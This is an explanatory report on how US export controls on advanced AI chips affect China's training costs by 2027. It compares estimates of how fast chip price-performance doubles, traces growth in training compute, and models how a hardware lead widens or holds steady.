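# How a lead in AI chips compounds: the two-year doubling of computing power and the cost of training AI in China and the United States by 2027

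## What is computing power, and which part of it doubles every two years?

Computing power, or compute, is a machine's capacity to do calculations. AI developers need a great deal of it. An AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training the model means running calculations over huge amounts of text or other data to correct those numbers a little at a time. Developers do this on specialised chips, and a dollar spent on these chips buys about twice as much computation every two years.

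Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced of these chips. Developers who have to keep using old chips miss each doubling, so a given training run costs them a growing multiple of what it costs a rival with new ones. Paul Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, put the multiple at roughly ten by 2027 if the American controls kept their technical threshold and worked as well as possible. How far to trust that number depends a good deal on what is doubling, because several things in computing grow exponentially at quite different speeds, and people tend to call all of them Moore's law.

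### Counting the arithmetic

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it does per second, written FLOP/s. The H100, an AI chip that the American company NVIDIA announced in 2022 and many in the field use as a yardstick, reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s (a one with fifteen zeros) with 16-bit numbers. A bit is a single binary digit. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but the chip processes them faster. The same H100 reaches 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, so a chip's stated speed means little without the number format.

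These are peak speeds, which no training run sustains. Parts of the chip stand idle while they wait for data from memory or for the results of other calculations. The share of the peak speed that a run achieves is called its utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models.

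Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP/s, run at 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 20% utilisation, the same computation would take 200 days.

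That is a realistic size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100s, using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate is calculated from the size of the model and its training data rather than from the chips. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), two to produce a prediction and four to work out the corrections, so the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed count, which gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more. At 40% utilisation, Meta's chips would have needed about 67 days for the smaller figure, which fits the two to four months that large runs usually take. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26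 FLOP, or fourteen times the worked example.

### What a dollar buys

Suppose each of the 10,000 chips costs a round $30,000. The buyer pays $300 million for a combined 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. That ratio is the chips' price-performance. After price-performance doubles once, $300 million buys 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and the original 10^19 FLOP/s costs $150 million.

The training run itself costs less than the chips, because the chips go on working afterwards. If they last four years, a run of 100 days uses up about 7% of their life, or some $20 million of the purchase price. (Electricity, buildings and staff come on top, and price-performance in this sense ignores them.)

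The number of chips is just the money spent on chips divided by the price of one. Put that into the formula for training compute and it becomes:

training compute = spending on chips × (speed per chip ÷ price per chip) × utilisation × time

The bracket is price-performance. Time needs a little care, since runs have been getting longer: Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier models, the most capable of their date, has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. But a run that lasts twice as long uses up twice as much of the chips' life. Anyone who charges the run for the chip life it consumes, as in the $20 million above, has already counted the extra time as spending. So if utilisation stays the same, two factors remain:

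growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Scharre uses the relation in this form, and most of the argument about China's position depends on it. "Growth" here means a factor, so if spending triples and price-performance doubles, compute grows sixfold. The current measurements in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* fit the relation fairly well. Training costs grow 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49 times, so training compute should grow 5.2 times a year. The measured growth is 5 times a year. The close agreement is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods.

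Utilisation is a bigger source of error when comparing two countries than when comparing two years. If one country's chips spend more of their time waiting for data, they provide less training compute per dollar even when peak speed per dollar is the same.

### Moore's law and the other doublings

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, chiefly transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. It goes back to *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), which Gordon Moore wrote as head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components on one chip makes each component cheaper, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore judged that this number was doubling every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

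By 1975 the most complex chips had kept to that pace, and Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). Complexity had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", which mostly meant wasting less of the chip's surface. Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so he predicted that the doubling would slow to once every two years by the end of the decade, which is the version people usually quote.

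NVIDIA's H100 AI chip has 80 billion transistors, and the company gives 336 billion for its Rubin chip of 2026. That is 4.2 times as many in about four years, or roughly a doubling every two years. But Rubin consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package, each with about 168 billion transistors, so the count per piece has only about doubled in that time.

Chip speed is a different quantity, though the two rose together for a long time because smaller transistors were also faster. Rick Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* (2023), an article on NVIDIA's website, explains that shrinking then ran into physical limits, such as the heat that small, fast devices can tolerate. Since then, gains in speed have had to come mostly from other sources. NVIDIA (2022), for example, compares the H100 with its predecessor, the A100. Peak speed with 16-bit numbers rose from 312 trillion FLOP/s to about 1,000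 trillion, a factor of 3.2. The H100 has 22% more of the blocks that do the arithmetic, each block does twice as much per clock cycle, and the clock runs about 1.3 times as fast, which together account for the factor of 3.2. Switching to 8-bit numbers gives another factor of two.

Over a longer stretch the pattern is starker. In William Dally's *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture (2026), NVIDIA's chief scientist attributed a 5,000-fold gain in the speed of a single AI chip over twelve years to the following sources:

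- Shorter numbers gave a factor of 32. The work of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so halving the length cuts the energy to about a quarter.
- Better manufacturing gave a factor of 3.
- Skipping multiplications by zero gave a factor of 2, and so did counting two joined pieces of silicon as one chip.
- Instructions that each set off many operations gave the rest, about 13 by division. Fetching and decoding an instruction on the older chips took some 20 times the energy of the single multiply-and-add that it triggered. A later instruction triggers 128 operations at once.

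Some of that 5,000 comes from counting operations on lower-precision numbers. A 4-bit operation can replace a 32-bit one only if the developer can make training work at the lower precision. In 2025, Erben and colleagues still described 16 bits as the industry standard, at least among developers who disclose the precision they use.

Manufacturing's small share may surprise readers who follow news about chip factories. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process, or node, after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a newer process that packs transistors more tightly, so "7 nanometre" is older than "4 nanometre". But the names no longer match any real dimension, and Dally called the numbers "a little bit made up". Going from 28 to 4 would be a sevenfold shrink if the names were literal, but the spacing of the metal wiring shrank by slightly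 less than a factor of three. Nodes still matter, because a designer limited to an old one has to find a large gain, a factor of three in performance per watt, somewhere else.

A faster chip doesn't necessarily provide more computing per dollar, either. If a new chip is 3.2 times as fast and costs twice as much, its price-performance is only 1.6 times as high. The two-year figure in the argument about China refers to price-performance. Scharre used a doubling time of 2.1 years, and Epoch AI now measures 1.7 years for the period since 2023. These figures are close to Moore's two years partly by coincidence, because little of the recent gain in speed came from smaller transistors.

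Training compute grows much faster than any of these, doubling about every five months according to Epoch AI, and better chips alone cannot produce that growth. Dally estimates that the compute needed to train a leading model rose 10 million-fold between 2012 and about 2024. The 5,000-fold gain per chip left a further factor of about 2,000, which developers supplied by spending more money, in terms of the identity above, to run thousands of chips in parallel.

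### Memory, the export measure and China

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of it, which deliver about 3 trillion bytes per second. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the chip can do over 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, or more than 600 for each 16-bit number. Unless the software reuses each number hundreds of times, the processor has to wait for data. Slow memory can therefore leave a fast processor's capacity unused, and American rules restrict HBM as a separate product.

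Those rules measure chip speed by total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the rules, defines TPP in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) as peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length cancels most of the advantage of quoting a speed in a shorter format. A score of 4,800 is enough by itself to put a data-centre chip in the most tightly controlled class. The A100, at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scores 4,992, just above the threshold, while the H100 scores about 16,000. TPP does not take price, memory or utilisation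 into account.

The Bureau first imposed these controls on October 7, 2022, restricting China's access to advanced computing chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave military modernisation and surveillance as the reasons, and argued that AI models trained on such chips could help design weapons. Scharre reports that American officials said at the time that the threshold would stay the same as new chips came out. If a fixed threshold holds, price-performance keeps doubling for everyone else, while a Chinese developer who depends on imports can raise training compute only by spending more. Better chips from Chinese factories would remove this limit, which is why the controls also cover the equipment for making them.

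## How fast have AI chips and training runs grown?

How quickly a developer with old chips falls behind depends on how quickly price-performance doubles for everyone else. The main estimates of that doubling time published since 2022 range from 1.7 to about 2.5 years. After five years, a dollar buys nearly eight times as much computation if the doubling time is 1.7 years, but only four times as much if it is 2.5 years. The estimates differ mostly because the researchers chose to count different things.

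### Four estimates of price-performance

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI gathered prices and peak speeds for 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA released between 2006 and 2021. Most AI developers train their models on GPUs. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted an exponential trend to the number of 32-bit floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per dollar, and estimated that it doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years.

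Developers of well-known AI models had used only 26 of the 470 GPUs. Price-performance in that group doubled every 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13). Hobbhahn and Besiroglu didn't trust this faster figure because AI labs were spending more on hardware every year, and if they moved from mid-range GPUs to the best ones, the chips they used would improve faster than chips in general. The GPUs with the best price-performance each month improved more slowly than the rest, doubling every 2.95 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and called two years too aggressive.

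A year later, the institute's estimate was closer to two years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) limited its sample to 47 chips common in machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. The 33 with usable prices gave a doubling time of 2.1 years for speed per dollar, the same as Scharre's figure, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 2.91 years. The researchers adjusted release prices for inflation. For chips that were available only for rent, such as Google's, they estimated a price from the rental rate, assuming that the cloud provider kept a 40% margin. They still measured speed with 32-bit numbers, and warned that this understates the value of chips designed for AI. An AMD gaming card offered the most 32-bit speed per dollar, but an NVIDIA card using 4-bit numbers offered about ten times as much.

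*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, 102 of them, released between 2007 and 2025. Their peak speed with 16-bit numbers grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Release prices also rose by about 15% a year, so 16-bit speed per dollar grew only 41% a year and took two years to double. With 32-bit numbers, speed per dollar grew 31% a year, doubling in about two and a half years. The price data are weak because NVIDIA usually announces no official price for its top chips and large customers negotiate their own. The per-dollar calculation therefore leaves out about a third of the GPUs.

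For the fourth estimate, Epoch AI added up the total processing performance (TPP) of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divided it by the money spent on them, so best-selling chips count for much more than chips that hardly anyone buys. The data cover 24 chips, including some from Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. The TPP that a dollar bought grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), which means it doubled every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3).

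That 49% is an average of uneven growth. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money was going to the H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as spending moved to Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation. The average dollar spent in 2025 bought 91% more computing power than in 2024. The twelve quarters include only one such change of generation, so a series that began or ended at another point in the cycle could give quite a different average.

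### Why the estimates differ

| Chips | Years | Speed | Price | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | At release | 2.5 years |
| 33 machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit | At release or derived from rent, inflation-adjusted | 2.1 years |
| About two-thirds of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | At release, not inflation-adjusted | 2.0 years |
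| 24 AI chips, weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | TPP | Estimated price paid, inflation-adjusted | 1.7 years |

The estimated doubling time depends on the number format. For the same line of products, Del Sozzo and colleagues get about two years with 16-bit numbers and two and a half with 32-bit numbers.

Part of the reason is circuits called tensor cores, which multiply whole grids of numbers at once. NVIDIA introduced them in 2017, a year after its first hardware for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's earlier studies tracked ordinary circuits and tensor cores separately, so neither trend included the jump between them. Del Sozzo and colleagues instead use the speed of each chip's fastest circuits. For GPUs from before 2016, which could handle 16-bit numbers only through software, they use the 32-bit speed. Tensor cores and 16-bit hardware together raised speeds roughly tenfold, and this dataset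 counts all of that as growth. Spread evenly over the eighteen years, it comes to nearly 14% a year. Buyers did get that gain, but it's a poor guide to the next few years unless a comparable step follows.

TPP is meant to be the same whatever number format a chip uses, which requires that halving the bits doubles the speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that going from 8 to 4 bits roughly triples the speed of NVIDIA's B300, a late version of Blackwell, from 4,500 to 14,000 trillion operations per second. The chip's TPP is therefore 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits.

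Epoch AI seems to have used the 4-bit speed. It rates the GB300, the form in which most large buyers get the B300, at about 200 times the performance of NVIDIA's 2016 P100. The P100's TPP is about 300, so the GB300's would be about 60,000, far above the 8-bit figure. The choice affects the growth estimate because the GB300 took more than half of the money spent on these chips in late 2025. Using its 8-bit speed in Epoch AI's quarterly data, with everything else unchanged, lowers the fitted growth from 49% to about 40% a year and raises the doubling time to two years. The slower rate applies to developers who train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

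Prices are also hard to compare. A release price stays the same throughout a chip's life, whereas Epoch AI lowers its price for the H100 from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Most other chips in its data keep a single price. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturers. Google's TPU v6e therefore looks two and a half times as good value as the GB300, though an outside buyer would probably have to pay more for it. In another series, Epoch AI prices each GPU at an eighth of the price of a complete eight-GPU server, so the figure includes the cost of the connections between chips.

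Inflation matters less. Epoch AI's sales-weighted growth is 45% a year in current dollars and 49% in constant dollars, so correcting for inflation would probably raise Del Sozzo and colleagues' per-dollar rates by a few percentage points.

In principle, the sales-weighted series is best for estimating training costs because it tracks what buyers bought, but its short span is a serious drawback. With the GB300 counted at its 8-bit speed, however, the series agrees closely with the eighteen-year record of NVIDIA's release prices, though the two methods have little in common. A doubling time of about two years therefore looks sound for chips on the open market, and Scharre's figure of 2.1 years has held up well. Since 2022, buyers in China have had a different selection of chips, some of which offer much less computing power per dollar.

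### Where the speed came from

Adding transistors made chips steadily faster. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, or grew about 27% a year, while speed on ordinary 32-bit circuits grew about 35% a year. Clock speeds showed no significant change, so most of the growth in 32-bit speed came from more transistors working in parallel.

Tensor cores and shorter number formats added further gains, in steps. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. A first-generation tensor core did 64 of each per cycle, multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers and adding a third. On the H100, tensor cores are about 7 times as fast as the ordinary 32-bit circuits when they use a 19-bit format that stands in for 32-bit numbers, 15 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, and 30 times as fast with 8-bit numbers. (Some of the 7-fold gain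 also comes from using fewer bits.) Average gains across all the AI chips in the data were smaller, about 8-fold with 16-bit numbers. The researchers estimated that the gains from the various formats equalled three to nine years of ordinary progress.

Shorter numbers also explain most of the gap between these growth rates and Huang's law. Named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang's law is the claim that AI chips improve much faster than Moore's law would suggest. A version NVIDIA presented in 2024 shows a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. The gain is measured from the P100's 16-bit speed of 19 trillion operations per second to the B200's 4-bit speed of 20,000 trillion, which counts operations skipped because they involve zeros. Shorter numbers and skipped zeros, both on Dally's list, account for a factor of about eight. That leaves a factor of about 130, or 84% a year, for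 a chip with two large pieces of silicon instead of the P100's one.

NVIDIA joined two pieces of silicon because a single piece could not get much larger. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose at most 858 square millimetres at a time, and the largest AI chips were already close to that limit. A second piece doubles a chip's speed, but the buyer has to pay for it, so larger packages raise speed per chip much more than price-performance. They also need more power. The rated power of NVIDIA's fastest GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

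NVIDIA freed some of the chip space it uses for AI arithmetic by cutting back on other functions, such as the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific computing often needs. The 64-bit speed of its top GPUs has fallen since the H100 of 2022. AI developers gain from this change and lose nothing, but NVIDIA can reassign the same space only once.

Memory has lagged behind computing power throughout. The amount of memory on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and the speed at which it delivers data each took over three years to double. Memory speed per dollar grew much more slowly, at less than 8% a year, doubling about every nine years. A program that spends all its time waiting for data would have gained almost nothing from the two-year doubling of computing power.

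So far, slow memory doesn't seem to have offset much of the gain in chip speed for training. Among 22 large models for which Epoch AI has estimates, utilisation rose slightly, by about 1.1 times a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2), though the sample is small. Running finished models depends more on memory, and the newest chips look better for this than their peak speeds suggest. Findings from November 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI chips* show the world's capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. The larger figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips.

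### Training runs, from 3.4 months to 5.2

Training compute has grown much faster than price-performance, though the first widely quoted estimate of its growth was too high. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. Doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase.

The researchers counted a model's operations directly when a publication described it in enough detail. Otherwise they estimated the total from the chips used and the training time, usually assuming 33% utilisation. For AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012 that trained on two GPUs for five or six days, the two methods agree to within 10%, at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* attributes part of the growth to custom hardware, but says the main cause was that researchers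 kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

The problem with the estimated doubling time of 3.4 months was its sample of 15 systems, the last of which used an unusually large amount of compute. That system was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, which spent most of its compute playing simulated games to produce its own training data. In 2021 another researcher, Lyzhov, extended the series and found that growth had practically stopped, with a doubling time of more than two years. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years before.

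Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems and concluded that both analyses had drawn one line through two groups. The compute used to train most models had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, after doubling about every 21 months before that. From late 2015, a few large companies also trained models with around a hundred times as much compute as the rest, and compute in this second group doubled only about every ten months. A single trend line is too steep if it starts with ordinary models and ends with the very large ones, and it can be nearly flat if it runs only between very large models. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that the division was partly subjective, since they first picked out the large models by intuition and justified the choice with a statistical threshold afterwards. The slower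 trend also rested on only 16 models.

In 2024, with three times as much data, Epoch AI dropped the division and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest when released. Their compute grew 5.3 times a year from 2010 to May 2024. Growth slowed after 2018, to about 4.2 times a year without two outlying AlphaGo systems and 3.3 times with them. The compute used for language models at first grew more than ninefold a year as they caught up with the largest systems in other fields. From mid-2020, compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

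Epoch AI then checked these rates against two later models. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. If training compute grew four to five times a year from that level, it would reach between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. For Google's Gemini Ultra, nine months later, the same growth would give between 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10^25.

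Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate is again fivefold growth a year since 2020 (90% interval four to six), or a doubling every 5.2 months. But extrapolating from GPT-3 no longer fits the largest known run as well. Fivefold growth a year would have brought the largest run to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, but the largest then known, Grok 4, was a tenth of that size. Even fourfold growth a year overshoots by a factor of about three. Costs have also grown more slowly than Epoch AI's trend. Using Epoch AI's database, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive known run rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. That is a doubling each year, compared with 3.5-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's trend.

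Growth at the very top may have slowed, or the biggest recent runs may be missing from the data. A run can enter these series only if someone outside the company can estimate its size, so the records alone can't show which explanation is right. This gap makes extending the fivefold trend to 2027 less certain.

### How much of the growth comes from chips?

Training compute is currently growing by a factor of 3.5 a year from higher spending, multiplied by a factor of 1.49 from better price-performance. Because the factors multiply, we can compare their contributions by counting doublings. Spending adds 1.8 doublings a year and price-performance just under 0.6, so better chips account for about a quarter of the growth and spending for the rest. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending.

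The chips' share of a quarter is approximate, because the trend in training compute starts in 2020, the trend in chips starts in 2023, and Epoch AI gives no starting year for its cost figure. Other reasonable inputs change the share a little. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) puts cost growth at about 2.8 times a year, which raises the share to 28%. Keeping cost growth at 3.5 times a year but assuming that price-performance doubles every 2.1 years lowers it to 21%.

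Another breakdown by Epoch AI, of the growth in training compute, doesn't use prices. In frontier models since 2018, speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of the run by 1.53. Counted in doublings, faster chips provided about 27% of the growth, more chips 41% and longer runs 33%. The 27% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of what buyers save from better chips, because faster chips also cost more.

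A developer who can't get better chips therefore loses the smaller part of the growth. To keep up with a fivefold trend, it would have to raise spending about fivefold a year instead of 3.5-fold. It may be able to afford that for a year, but the extra spending compounds each year.

Longer runs account for a third of the growth in training compute, but that can't continue. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, since a developer who waits can start on better chips. It expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster.

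The supply of chips also limits how fast training runs can grow. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Training runs that grow fivefold a year therefore use a rising share of the world's chips, even after accounting for the longer time they take, and that can't continue indefinitely.

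Better chips also account for more of the growth in total supply than of the growth in the largest runs. According to Epoch AI's data, buyers spent about 1.6 times as much on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier and got 2.8 times the processing performance, or 2.3 times if the GB300 is counted at its 8-bit speed. Better chips accounted for around half of that increase. That share is higher than usual because buyers were moving to Nvidia's Blackwell chips that year, but a country that cares about its total computing power still has more to lose from old hardware than the breakdown of growth in the largest runs suggests.

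### Can chips keep improving?

Transistors can't shrink forever. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains that smaller transistors need less energy to switch, so at some point random heat motion is enough to disturb them. Electrons also leak through barriers only a few atoms thick.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates when such limits will stop progress. Its model is based on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, and transistor size and the number of cores explain nearly all of the growth in their speed. The model extends both trends until they hit a limit. In most of the simulations, transistors stop shrinking at between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, with a median date of 2030. Designers can then still fit in more cores by using fewer transistors for each, until about 2033. The model predicts that progress will end between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14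 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

Those speeds are for 32-bit numbers on ordinary circuits, which limits how far the forecast applies to AI. By 2023 an NVIDIA GPU, the L40, had reached 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s on that measure, close to the lower end of the supposed ceiling. The H100's tensor cores had already reached the upper end with 16-bit numbers. The model leaves out tensor cores and chips that stack circuits in layers. It measures transistor size by the nominal length in the name of the manufacturing process. The researchers checked that these lengths had changed in step with the smallest part of the transistor, but a limit in nanometres is hard to apply to a nominal length.

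Other forecasts disagree about how much denser chips can become. A 2022 industry roadmap projected that the shrinking of basic dimensions would level off around 2028. A 2021 analysis cited by Epoch AI concluded that transistor density could increase a further 20-fold to 100-fold, depending on whether manufacturers can make stacking work. More recently, the forum post *The pace of progress, 4 years later* argued that transistor density had held up better than its author once expected, and that published limits often greatly understate what is possible.

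NVIDIA's chips suggest that growth in transistor counts has slowed but not stopped. From the H100 to Rubin, the number of transistors on each piece of silicon took about four years to double, compared with 2.9 years in Epoch AI's data up to 2023. The four-year figure compares only two products, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the view that the industry is still shrinking transistors while gaining less from it each year.

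The sources that made up the difference are easier to judge, and several are nearly used up. NVIDIA's chips have gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, and Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the numbers can keep getting shorter. A 2-bit number has only four possible values. Tensor cores have already replaced ordinary circuits in AI work. Larger packages can still make each chip faster, but the buyer pays for the extra silicon. If nothing new replaces these sources, price-performance will depend more on transistors again, and the doubling time should lengthen.

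None of this is likely to matter much by 2027, because that is the earliest date in Epoch AI's range and most of the chips that developers will buy that year are already in production or well into development. Over a longer period, prices may have further to fall than one would expect based on physical limits alone, because NVIDIA earns a high margin on its GPUs. The TPU v6e, at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, delivers two and a half times as much processing performance per dollar as the GB300. At 40% growth a year, technical progress would take more than two and a half years to produce a gain that large. Competition could close part of the gap without any improvement in the chips.

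## When does a hardware lead widen, and when does it stay the same?

Suppose a leader always buys the newest chips, whose price-performance doubles every T years, while a follower has to buy older ones. The cost multiple is what a training run costs the follower divided by what the same run costs the leader. It depends on how many years the follower's chips are behind:

cost multiple = 2^(lag ÷ T)

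The formula gives the number of times the leader's chips have doubled in computing power since they were as good as the follower's are now. It assumes that both sides have the same utilisation and that an old chip still costs what it did when it was new. On those assumptions, the lead widens only if the lag gets longer.

### Three kinds of follower

If the follower's hardware is frozen, it can get nothing better than the chips of a fixed year, so its lag grows by a year every year. After t years, the follower pays 2^(t/T) times as much as the leader for the same training run, where T is the doubling time in years. With Scharre's doubling time of 2.1 years, this multiple reaches 1.9 after two years, 3.7 after four and 10 after seven. It grows because the leader's cost falls while the follower's stays the same. A run that uses up $20 million of chip life still costs the follower $20 million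 seven years later, when the leader pays $2 million.

A follower with a constant lag gets every generation of chips L years late. The multiple is 2^(L/T), which is 2.7 for a lag of three years. It will still be 2.7 in ten years, because the follower improves as fast as the leader.

The follower may also improve steadily but more slowly. If the leader's chips double every two years and the follower's every three, then after six years the leader has had three doublings and the follower two, so the leader's chips have become twice as good relative to the follower's. In general, the ratio doubles every

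(follower's T × leader's T) ÷ (follower's T − leader's T)

years, here 3 × 2 ÷ 1, or six. The lag grows by four months a year. If the follower's chips doubled every two and a half years instead, the ratio would take ten years to double, so a small difference in pace takes a long time to matter.

The table compares the cost multiple with the absolute gap, which is how much more computing power the leader gets per dollar. One unit is the computing power that a dollar bought the leader in year zero.

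| Case | Multiple after 2, 4 and 7 years | Absolute gap after 2, 4 and 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen hardware, T = 2.1 | 1.9, 3.7, 10 | 0.9, 2.7, 9.1 |
| Constant lag of 3 years, T = 2.1 | 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 | 1.2, 2.4, 6.3 |
| Leader doubles every 2 years, follower every 3 | 1.3, 1.6, 2.2 | 0.4, 1.5, 6.3 |

The absolute gap grows in all three cases, even when the follower's computing power grows at the same rate as the leader's, so a growing difference in FLOP/s isn't evidence that a lead is compounding. The difference shows how many more training runs of a fixed size the leader can do, but the cost of matching the leader depends on the ratio of their computing power.

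The doubling of price-performance doesn't widen a lead by itself. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat price-performance as the number of operations a dollar buys. If that number is the same for everyone, a developer who spends ten times as much as a rival gets ten times the compute, both before and after chips improve. The ratio changes if one of them has access to better chips or increases its spending faster. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest investors have historically increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap even when everyone can buy the same chips.

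Actual chips come in generations, so the multiple changes in steps. A three-year lag could put a follower one generation behind at one moment and two at another. The formulas also take the doubling times as given, which would be wrong if more computing power helped the leader design better chips or AI systems sooner.

### The newest chip and the installed stock

Developers train on a stock of chips they have built up over several years. In the frozen case, the gap between two such stocks is smaller than the gap between the newest chips in each.

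Suppose a leader and a follower each spend the same amount on chips once a year for seven years, starting with identical chips. Price-performance doubles every two years for the leader and never improves for the follower. The follower gets one unit of computing power each year and ends up with 7. The leader gets 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 and 8 units, about 25 in all. The leader's newest chips provide eight times as much computing power per dollar as the follower's, but its total computing power is only about 3.6 times as large.

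Assuming that spending stays the same every year makes the lead look smaller, though, because it gives old purchases a lot of weight. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 1.9 each year. If both sides in the example raised their spending at that rate, the leader's stock would be 6.1 times the follower's.

Most of the world's stock of AI chips is new. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a year old make up about 70% of the stock at any time. The largest clusters tend to use older chips. In December 2025, according to IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, NVIDIA's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) supplied just over half as much installed computing power as the newer Blackwell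 generation. Yet 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still consisted mainly of Hoppers. A training run usually needs a large cluster, so the newest chip on sale may be better than the ones the leader is using.

Retiring old chips can widen or narrow the gap. If both sides in the equal-spending example keep only their four latest purchases, the leader loses its three weakest, which provide 18% of its computing power. The follower's chips are all equally good, so it loses three-sevenths of its computing power, or 43%, and the leader's advantage rises from 3.6 times to 5.1 times. But the follower has little reason to scrap working chips when it can't buy better ones. If it keeps all seven purchases and only the leader retires its three oldest, the advantage falls to 2.9 times.

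The news site SpaceDaily cites a Meta study of its Llama model that found an annual chip failure rate of 9%. If 9% of each side's chips failed for good every year, the leader's advantage in the example would be about 4.0 instead of 3.6.

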